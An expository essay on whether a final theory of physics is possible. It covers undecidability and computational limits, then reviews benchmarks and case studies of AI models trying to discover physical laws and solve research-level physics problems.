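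These results depend on whole numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary geometry, which can't define the whole numbers, has axioms that prove or disprove every statement in its language. But physicists count particles, so a theory of everything would almost certainly include arithmetic.

### From unprovable statements to "no final theory"

Hawking had once suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the twentieth century, but in his 2002 lecture he doubted that a finite number of statements could ever express one. He began with a simple link to Gödel, arguing that because a physical theory is a mathematical model, unprovable mathematics could make some physical questions unanswerable. For example, nobody had proved in 2002 that one can always divide an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, each containing a prime number of blocks. But Hawking set this example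 aside because one can try all the divisions for any particular number of blocks.

He argued mainly that people and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as G does. Storing a model also takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The information a black hole can hold is proportional to its surface area, so no model could record the quantum state at every point of space.

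Under that limit, a sphere with a radius of one metre could still hold about $10^{70}$ bits, far more than anyone expects the basic laws to need. The limit rules out a complete record of the universe inside the universe, but the laws could fit on a page. Self-reference is not a problem by itself either. People have built a pattern in the Game of Life that runs the Game of Life, whose rules fit in one sentence. Hawking defined complete laws as ones that allow predictions of any accuracy, a definition that combines stating a theory with computing predictions from it.

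Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, tried to make the argument rigorous. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a finite, consistent set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference, and require it to express arithmetic and account for all physical phenomena. Gödel's theorem then implies that some true statements in the theory's language are unprovable. They conclude that a purely algorithmic theory of everything is impossible, and propose adding a "non-algorithmic" layer that certifies truths no computation could derive. Since any simulation runs an algorithm, they also conclude that our universe cannot be a simulation.

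The argument is weak where Faizal and colleagues equate unprovable statements with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, because they don't derive this. They also cite a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's as showing that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. But the statement that a particular random billion-digit number equals itself is very complex and easy to prove. Chaitin's theorem shows only that a given set of axioms cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than some limit.

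They support the non-algorithmic layer with an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people can see that G is true while a computer cannot. If so, people could understand parts of physics that no superintelligence running on a computer could. But a person knows that G is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and for a complicated theory they usually don't. Both people and computers can prove that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true.

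Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent reply, uses the Game of Life to make the central objection. Some questions about the game are undecidable, but computing its next step doesn't require answering them. Showing that no algorithm could reproduce our universe would require evidence that natural processes solve problems that no computer can, and nobody has any. This objection seems decisive. A finite set of rules can be fully known even when no general method exists for answering some questions about them, usually questions about whether something will ever happen.

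A complete theory would also leave many truths unproved for more ordinary reasons. For example, if quantum chance is fundamental, the laws do not determine when a particular radium atom will decay.

Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, claims that physicists can never decide whether a theory is final unless spacetime is discrete and the world is finite. Most theories treat space as a continuum, and the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether any size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. But logicians have shown that neither answer would yield any new theorem about whole numbers, so it is hard to see how the question could change a calculated prediction. A simpler reason to doubt that anyone could prove a theory final is that it might pass every test up to some energy and fail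 above it.

Kiefer also describes a more serious problem in one approach to quantum gravity, where a prediction is a sum over all possible shapes of four-dimensional spacetime. Robert Geroch and James Hartle pointed out in 1986 that no algorithm can always decide whether two such shapes are the same, so no computer could carry out the sum as written. Denef and Douglas, in *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, call this idea paradoxical but not inconsistent. It would mean that nature can compute things ordinary computers can't, and people might then look for measurements that reveal the results. They know of no evidence for this in string theory.

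### A material that encodes a computer

Undecidable questions arise in the equations physicists use for materials. A material has a spectral gap if lifting it out of its lowest-energy state takes some minimum amount of energy, however large the sample. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can always tell from the forces between neighbouring particles whether a material has a spectral gap.

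They did this by designing a material that encodes a computer. It is a flat square grid of identical quantum particles, and the same forces act between neighbours everywhere. The construction works as follows:

- One of the numbers describing the forces is an angle whose binary digits encode a program's input.
- The lowest-energy state of part of the system contains every step of the computation at once, as a quantum superposition.
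- A pattern of tiles that never repeats marks out squares of larger and larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square, so some copies always have enough room.
- Reaching the end of the program costs a little energy.

If the program stops, every sufficiently large square adds some energy, and the total increases without limit as the grid grows. A separate, simple state then has the lowest energy, with a clear gap above it. If the program never stops, there is no gap. A general method for deciding whether a gap exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For some materials of this kind, the standard axioms of mathematics therefore also do not settle whether there is a gap.

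The strict undecidability result applies only to an infinite grid, and real samples are finite. A grid of 10 by 10 two-state particles has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, basic configurations. That is far too many for today's computers, but a large enough computer could calculate the two lowest energies and subtract them.

Still, a sample of one of these materials may look gapless at every size anyone has studied, then suddenly develop a gap when it grows past some threshold, and no algorithm can calculate that threshold in general. Physicists often extrapolate from small systems to large ones, which would give the wrong answer for such a material.

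Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as "highly artificial", and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. They did not know whether small changes to the forces would destroy the undecidable behaviour. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the proof from grids of particles to chains, but according to *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026), the undecidable behaviour of chains is unstable.

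Cubitt and colleagues say that their methods cannot show that any of the well-known open problems is undecidable. Kiefer therefore goes too far in suggesting that their result makes it undecidable whether the theory of quarks explains why nobody ever sees a quark on its own.

### Predicting the universe from inside it

A machine that predicts the universe is part of it. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that for any such machine, there is a yes-or-no question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly.

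Suppose a computer will display "yes" or "no" at noon, in a universe with deterministic laws. Let H be the set of states that the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display shows "yes" at noon. We ask the computer whether the universe will be *outside* H at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong. More computing time doesn't help, nor does the ability to solve the halting problem. The computer fails even if someone has written the correct answer into its program.

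The question is in effect about the computer's own answer, and few people would want to ask it. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, and proves that for any single question, there is a device that can answer it. The theorem holds whatever the laws of physics are, so it does not prevent their discovery.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no substantially faster way to find its outcome than to follow every step. He often illustrates this with rows of black and white cells, in which each row determines the next.

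In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours in the row above was black. Starting from a single black cell, one can find the colour of any cell in the millionth row from about 20 binary digits, without working out the rows before it. Rule 30 is almost as simple. A cell turns black if either the cell above and to its left was black, or at least one of the other two above it was, but not both. Wolfram thinks rule 30 has no such shortcut. Computing its first million rows takes about $10^{12}$ cell updates.

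Wolfram's belief about rule 30 is a conjecture, but computer scientists have proved that there is a limit to how quickly some problems can be solved. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the input. If much of nature is like this, someone who knew the final laws would often have to run a long simulation or wait to see what happened. They could still predict many averages, as engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

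### Searching for the right vacuum

The string landscape poses a more practical problem, because finding our world in it could mean searching an enormous number of candidates. Denef and Douglas asked whether a clever algorithm could avoid checking them one by one.

Computer scientists call a problem easy, or in the class P, if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly *check* a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

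A standard NP-complete problem is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Take the list 14, 25, 37, 41, 58 and the target 103. Checking that 25 + 37 + 41 = 103 is quick, but finding that answer could mean trying all 32 possible selections, and every extra number on the list doubles the number of selections. Finding a small cosmological constant is similar, because many large contributions have to cancel. Denef and Douglas proved that in Bousso and Polchinski's model, deciding whether any choice of fluxes gives a constant within a given narrow range is NP-complete.

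They also considered a simpler model in which each of many fields can take one of two energies. A computer that tests a billion combinations per second would finish in about two weeks with 50 fields, but would need $10^{104}$ years with 400. *Understanding the landscape* notes that finding a constant of $10^{-122}$ may require searching through $10^{122}$ candidates.

However, NP-completeness describes the worst cases in a family of ever larger problems. If string theory has only finitely many vacua, the term does not strictly apply, as Denef and Douglas point out. Individual cases can also be much easier than the worst. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is NP-hard in simple models, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet natural proteins fold quickly. Evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, which most random sequences don't.

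*Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant* (Bao, Bousso and colleagues, 2017) showed how much a good algorithm can help in the two-energy model. With about 407 fields, at least one combination should give a cosmological constant as small as the observed one. The table uses the paper's formulas for the fastest methods known in 2017, ignores constant factors and assumes $10^{18}$ steps per second, far faster than any quantum computer can run.

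| Method for 407 fields | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | $3\times10^{122}$ | $10^{97}$ years |
| Best ordinary algorithm | $5\times10^{35}$ | 14 billion years |
| Best quantum algorithm | $3\times10^{29}$ | 11,000 years |

With a billion fields, the problem becomes easy. Bao and colleagues used a method that repeatedly replaces two large numbers with their difference, and they found a constant of about $10^{-120}$ within hours on one processor. But a billion fields allow roughly $10^{300{,}000{,}000}$ solutions, so finding one gives almost no information about which vacuum is ours. Denef and Douglas describe a general trade-off in which the more precisely a condition picks out a single world, the harder that world tends to be to find.

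The toy model also has no known connection to string theory, and the fast method does not easily extend to Bousso and Polchinski's model. In realistic models, even confirming that a candidate is stable can be hard. Halverson and Ruehle (2018) showed in *Computational complexity of vacua and near-vacua in field and string theory* that finding stable or long-lived vacua involves one hard problem nested inside another, although near-vacua are easy to find.

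Bao and colleagues point out that physicists could identify our vacuum in the toy model with only 407 measurements if they had the technology to measure each field directly. So experiments could replace an astronomically long calculation, even for someone who already had the complete theory.

### What it costs to compute from known laws

Physicists already face this difficulty with a theory they trust. Quantum chromodynamics, the 1973 theory of quarks and the strong force, in principle determines the mass of the proton, but no one has found a formula for it. The masses of the proton's three quarks account for only about 1% of the total, and nearly all the rest comes from the energy of the quarks' motion and of the strong force.

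Instead, physicists replace spacetime with a grid and calculate an average over all possible values of the strong force's field. A grid with 48 points in each direction of space and 64 in time has about 7 million points. Describing the field on it once takes about 226 million numbers, and a supercomputer has to sample many such descriptions. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used this method to calculate a mass of 936 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 3.6%. The measured mass is 938 MeV. They needed three other measured masses to set the quark masses and the overall scale.

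Later calculations have been more precise, but each extra digit takes 100 times as many random samples. Experimenters know the proton's mass to better than one part in a billion. Matching that precision would take about $10^{15}$ times as many samples as the 2008 calculation, as well as much finer grids. Nuclei are even harder to calculate because the random noise grows exponentially with the number of protons and neutrons. Kiefer notes that nuclear physicists still rely on simplified models in their everyday work.

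Checking a vacuum's cosmological constant would require far more precision. Denef and Douglas estimate that physicists would need to calculate the Standard Model's contribution alone to about 60 digits. The usual method adds up smaller and smaller corrections, but after a certain point the corrections start to grow, and for the strong force this limits the accuracy to well short of 60 digits. Denef and Douglas know of no reason a better method could not exist.

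### What quantum computers and AI change

Quantum computers would help most with predictions from known quantum theories. To describe 300 two-state particles, an ordinary computer needs up to $2^{300}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer can represent the same state with 300 quantum bits. It could simulate particle collisions moment by moment, or matter as dense as a neutron star, where ordinary sampling fails because positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

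For a search with no useful structure, the gain is much smaller. A quantum computer typically reduces $T$ steps to about $\sqrt{T}$, so $10^{122}$ becomes $10^{61}$. At a billion steps per second, that would still take more than $10^{44}$ years. Quantum computers also can't solve undecidable problems, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly.

AI systems that run on computers face the same limits, but they can be very good at finding structure in particular cases. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well even though the general problem is NP-hard. It learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures. String theory has no such collection, since people have observed only one vacuum and have not identified which of the theory's solutions describes it.

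Neural networks can also learn directly from equations, as they did with the curled-up shapes used to calculate quark masses. Evaluating each candidate then takes far less computation, but the number of candidates stays the same.

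## Tests in which machines look for laws of physics

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can give today's programs data from a world whose laws the researchers know and see what the programs find. Interpreting the result requires knowing what the program started with, because people have often built part of the answer into the choice of variables, the scoring or the training text.

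### Eureqa and AI Feynman

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University recorded the motion of pendulums and spring-mounted masses and gave the measurements to a program later known as Eureqa. The program started with random formulas, kept the best ones, and altered and combined them to make the next generation. After more than a day of computing, it found the formula for the total energy of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically.

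Schmidt and Lipson said the program had no prior knowledge of physics, but they had chosen to measure angles and speeds, supplied sine and cosine as building blocks, and told the program to look for a quantity that stays constant. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer later pointed out that part of the scoring also implicitly contained Newton's second law.

AI Feynman, a 2020 program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Eureqa managed 71. Newton's law of gravity shows how AI Feynman works:

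$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2+(z_2-z_1)^2}$$

There are nine inputs: $G$, two masses and six coordinates. Both sides of the equation must have the same units, which reduces the nine inputs to six pure numbers. A neural network fitted to the data then shows that only the differences between some of the coordinates matter, which leaves four. One of these, the ratio of the masses, multiplies everything else, so the program can split it off. The rest is simple enough to find by fitting a polynomial.

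The method is clever, but Udrescu and Tegmark gave the program a table in which every column was a relevant quantity with its units. Kepler, by contrast, had no data on mass. Working out which quantities belong in the table is much of the work of discovering a law.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built much less into their model. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not been trained on.

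To find out whether the network had learned anything like gravity, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a formula-finding program to summarise its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them wrong. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

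The network could predict orbits so well without a law of gravity because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Each planet therefore repeats the same ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without calculating forces. Kepler also described the orbits as ellipses without having Newton's law of gravity. Part of the task may also have been impossible. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could infer almost nothing about that mass from a list of positions, yet the formula for the force requires it. This might explain a formula that omits the planet's mass, but not one that omits the distance.

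*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asked why the forces had failed to appear, and traced the problem largely to how far back the network could look. If $x_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then approximately

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A network given the whole past orbit can fit a curve to it. One given only the last few positions has to calculate the acceleration, and when the researchers restricted a transformer in this way (after some other changes to make its predictions smooth and stable), it developed an internal representation of the force. Transformers can therefore learn the law, though good prediction doesn't guarantee that they have. But the restriction builds in an assumption from physics, that the present state determines what happens next, and the researchers already knew that Newton's laws have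 this form. A more capable system could try such assumptions itself, but it would need some reason to prefer the one that gives forces, since ellipses predict the data just as well.

### The Einstein test

Today's language models were trained on text about relativity, so their knowledge of it doesn't show that they would have discovered it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

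The choice of year strongly affects what the test measures. Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would have it in its training data. The test would still be hard, but it would measure the model's ability to develop that idea into general relativity more than its ability to come up with the idea.

Michael Hla tried a version with an earlier cutoff. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900, which excludes both quantum theory and relativity. Hla then described observations that had led physicists to the new theories, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. Some of its answers included the claims that light comes in definite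 quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent at any one place, which are close to Einstein's ideas of 1905 and 1907. But the model did not develop either idea into a theory, and Hla thought it was too small to reason properly.

The near-hits are hard to interpret. Nineteenth-century books discussed Newton's old theory that light consists of particles, so a sentence about packets of light might just repeat that theory. A model that produces many answers will also sometimes produce one that sounds right to a reader who knows what to look for. It would have been much more convincing if the model had worked out that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency, which is the part of Einstein's proposal that experimenters could check. Hla also chose which observations to describe, whereas physicists in 1900 had a long list of puzzles and nobody to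 tell them which few would overturn physics.

The largest such model, with 13 billion parameters, is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, because the text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. But researchers could test whether Talkie can arrive at later discoveries, and Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. In physics, the neutron and the anti-electron, both found in 1932, would be natural choices.

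Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a model. An earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through books catalogued with the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old ones. A single footnote about curved spacetime could spoil an Einstein test. Modern knowledge could also get in through the present-day Claude models that Levine and colleagues used to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. The researchers accept that this influences Talkie's behaviour. A judge trained on modern physics might reward answers that lean towards relativity.

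The biggest problem is size. The table compares these models with Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The last column uses a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Operations to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | $4\times10^{20}$ |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | $2\times10^{22}$ |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $4\times10^{25}$ |

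Llama 3.1 is no longer near the frontier, yet it took about 2,000 times as much computation as Talkie and almost 90,000 times as much as Hla's model. Small models struggle with university physics even when textbooks are in their training data. If a model can't follow a derivation of general relativity that was in its training data, we can't infer from its failure to invent one whether the evidence available in 1911 was sufficient, and we can infer very little about a superintelligence.

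Training a bigger model on the same text would only partly solve this, because old text is scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would leave less. Much of the text also has many scanning errors. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's training text is also mostly in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from published in German.

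A success would be more informative than a failure. If a model with no leaked knowledge wrote down the field equations and calculated Mercury's orbit from them, it would show that a machine could do what Einstein did with the data available to him, but not that today's data are enough for quantum gravity.

### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid both leakage and the shortage of old text by testing models on invented laws. A frontier model can then use everything it learned in training, but the training data does not contain the answer.

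NewtonBench, one of the first large tests of this kind, contains 324 tasks based on altered versions of familiar laws, for instance with a changed exponent. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) thought this left the model too little to work out, because it already knew which quantities mattered. For *DiscoverPhysics*, they built 22 stranger worlds, some with forces that reverse from time to time, invisible particles or extra dimensions. The model places test particles, gets noisy recordings of their motion, and decides what to try next. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation. It passes only if its predictions are within 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

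In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when given five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36% respectively. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, but it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving its explanations as it ran more experiments. Both did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as unseen matter or an additional dimension. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use such models to study dark matter, although Wiemann and colleagues attribute most of the failures to too little experimenting, which more capable models might correct.

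*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing the no-data claim. The researchers altered 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. Models had to find each altered law with no observations, with a fixed set of four, or with experiments they chose themselves. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did when it had no list of candidate formulas. The first number in each cell is the share of runs in which all its predictions were close enough, and the second is the share in which it also found the exact formula.

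| What the model could observe | Real classic laws | Altered classic laws | Altered recent laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% / 37% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Four fixed observations | 100% / 67% | 20% / 0% | 42% / 10% |
| Experiments of its own choosing | 100% / 63% | 95% / 2% | 99% / 17% |

All nine models scored zero on the altered laws when they had no data. This is unsurprising, since no amount of intelligence could reveal which change Zhao and colleagues had made, but it illustrates the argument from consistent alternatives. GPT-6 Astra often gave the right answer for real laws without data because it remembered them. Someone who saw only the results for real laws might think it had derived them.

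In the last row, where GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiments, it could predict almost everything but seldom found the exact formula. It often fitted a flexible curve, such as a polynomial, instead of looking for a physical reason. This can work over a limited range. For example, the polynomial $x - x^3/6$ matches $\sin x$ to within about 0.05% at $x = 0.5$, but at $x = 3$ it gives $-1.5$, while the true value is about 0.14. Predictions inside the tested range may not distinguish the two formulas, which is a small-scale example of underdetermination. The exact-match standard is also strict. Even for the real relations from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in only 19% of runs, though its predictions were good enough in all of them.

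Models did not always do better when they chose their own experiments. On the altered recent laws, GPT-6 Astra predicted well in 65% of runs when it received eight fixed observations, but in 31% when it chose its experiments and had used no more than eight. Its advantage when choosing came from being able to continue, sometimes for hundreds of observations. Weaker models often did worse with their own experiments than with four fixed ones.

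Other tests have found the same gap between predicting and understanding. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used 118 problems with real data from six sciences and found that a formula can fit the data well and still be scientifically invalid.

In all these tests, the model knows that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and let them push and throw things and build instruments, without mentioning that anything was unusual. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law differed from ordinary physics. A discovery counted only if the model's final report stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments.

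GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in the same share of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, which suggests how much Hla may have helped his model by choosing the observations. When they took away its ability to build instruments, the rate fell to 4.8%. Letting it take 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

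Some of these weaknesses look fixable, because low scores partly reflect careless handling of evidence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines why a small Gemini model failed on NewtonBench. Most often, the model made claims that its own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, it identified evidence that contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues then built a system that makes a model record every hypothesis, check each one against all the data so far, and review the whole record before answering. With the same number of experiments, this cut prediction errors on the DiscoverPhysics worlds by up to 94% and raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to a fifth.

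Invented worlds are still much easier than ours in some ways. Experiments are instant and free, the laws are short, and a person designed each world to be solvable. Nothing in them resembles the Planck scale, where the relevant experiments are out of reach.

### Whether language models can form new axioms

Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models will fail the Einstein test because they lack abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something surprising, and that this has nothing to do with their size. The paper starts from a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist begins with experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and compares these with experience. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at deduction and at finding patterns in data, which he calls induction.

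Zahavy's case study is general relativity. He argues that induction could not have produced it, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data. A program designed to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce, and might have explained Mercury's orbit with an extra planet, as astronomers did. Deduction could not have produced the theory's axioms either, since it has to start from them. Einstein got his main axiom by imagining what a person would feel in a closed box accelerating through space. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they have no physical experience, and that they would need a realistic simulated world in which to try things out.

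He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, including correcting the mistake about weak gravity that delayed Einstein for years. He also thinks a model might identify the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's equations. So the disagreement is only about where the assumptions come from.

The argument about induction is weaker than it looks. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity acts on are separate quantities that happen to be equal. A program looking for the shortest description of the data would have a reason to merge them, and Einstein built general relativity on their equality. Zahavy anticipates a similar objection and replies that the simplicity of general relativity is visible only in hindsight, because a search has to pass through more complicated mathematics first. He is probably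 right that this makes the theory hard to find. But more computing power and better methods can make a hard search easier, so the difficulty is not a structural limit.

Later results also count against the strongest version of Zahavy's claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' scenes, a constant force pushed a red ball north, and any push or throw switched the force off for ten counts of the clock. While GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball, the red one started moving. The model postponed a planned collision test, measured the delay, tried pushing the blue ball, and worked out the rule, without being told that there was anything to explain. Zahavy uses "abduction" to mean inventing a hypothesis to account for a surprise, and the model did this from written observations, without any bodily sense of motion.

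However, it did so with familiar concepts, since a law in which a force pauses is odd but still describes a force. Replacing force with the curvature of spacetime is a much larger step, and none of these tests required a model to invent a concept like that. The results also support Zahavy's practical suggestion, since GPT-6 Astra did much better when it could build things and try them out.

A fair test of the jump itself would need a model trained only on text up to 1906, which would cover special relativity but not the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The prompts could not mention a falling man or a closed box. The model would also have to be good enough to follow the mathematics, and nobody has yet trained a model of that quality on old text alone.

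## What AI has done in theoretical physics

A model trained on modern physics can't take the Einstein test, but physicists can ask it questions whose answers nobody has published. By late 2026 the best models answered almost all such questions correctly when the task was a well-defined calculation. One of them helped write a much-publicised theory of quantum gravity, but critics found serious gaps in the theory within days.

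### Problems that take an expert a day

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind coordinated the test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. They asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems, which range from fluid flow to gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or so, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer.

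One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black hole in a model with four spacetime dimensions. The Page time is roughly when a black hole's radiation starts to carry out the information that fell in. The solver has to find an earlier paper about a five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically while avoiding errors near the points where terms become infinite. Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, still needed about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

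Each model tried the full set once with web search and once without, and got no hints. The costs are at list prices.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

Astra's correct answers cost about $2.37 each. With only one run, small differences in score could be due to chance. A model that gets 92% right on average would score 49 or 50 out of 50 about one time in twelve, so web search may not have helped Astra. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of that literature.

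Astra initially scored nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans recounts that the researchers then showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra argued that the experts had made the mistakes, and when the experts checked, they agreed. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin had written one of the faulty solutions. He now gives Astra one of his old papers every day to check for errors, and it nearly always finds something to comment on.

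Faulty answer keys and grading can make models look worse than they are, which makes the models' rate of improvement hard to judge. In late 2025, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 9.1% on CritPt, a set of unpublished research problems from more than 50 physicists. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are more advanced than CritPt's, yet models score higher on theirs. They suggest inaccurate grading as a possible reason.

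One of the 50 problems was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and no model solved it. This was the closest of the 50 to finding a law from data. But the failure is weak evidence about whether models can find laws, because the problem was also something of a trick question whose solution plays on the wording.

The other problems mostly ask the solver to extend a known result with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A newer benchmark, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), instead uses whole research projects that physicists drew from their own theoretical, computational and experimental work.

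### New results with help from AI

Some of the best examples of AI helping with new physics come from scattering amplitudes. Gluons, which carry the strong force, can spin in either direction around their line of motion. In February 2026, Andrew Strominger, Alexandru Lupsasca and three colleagues showed that the tree-level amplitude can be nonzero when exactly one gluon in a collision spins in the opposite direction to the rest. Textbooks give this amplitude as zero, but the usual argument relies on the gluons' momenta not being specially aligned, and it fails for certain alignments.

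The physicists chose the question and worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, which gave very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours. The formula corrects a common mistaken belief, but it doesn't change predictions for collider experiments, because the alignments need complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), released three weeks later, reports a similar result for gravity.

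AI has also done calculations that are long but not conceptually new. Physicists often calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections, and each "loop" adds a more complicated set of particles that briefly appear and vanish. In September 2026, Anthropic published a nine-loop calculation by Claude, which Chandra and colleagues cite as a well-defined problem that an agent solved autonomously.

Nathaniel Craig's work with Astra addresses a more basic gap. Physicists can calculate the proton's mass by replacing spacetime with a grid, but they have struggled to put the whole Standard Model on one. A massless particle moving in one dimension has energy $E = p$, where $p$ is its momentum, in units where the speed of light is 1. On a grid with spacing $a$, the simplest version of this becomes

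$$E = \frac{\sin(pa)}{a}$$

Near $p=0$ this is the same as before. But the sine also crosses zero at $p = \pi/a$, where it slopes the other way, so the grid contains an extra particle that moves in the opposite direction. In three dimensions, some of the extra particles have the opposite handedness. The strong force acts equally on left- and right-handed particles, so physicists can remove the extras fairly easily. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, and removing the extras tends to break the symmetry the force depends on. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under quite general assumptions, the extras are unavoidable.

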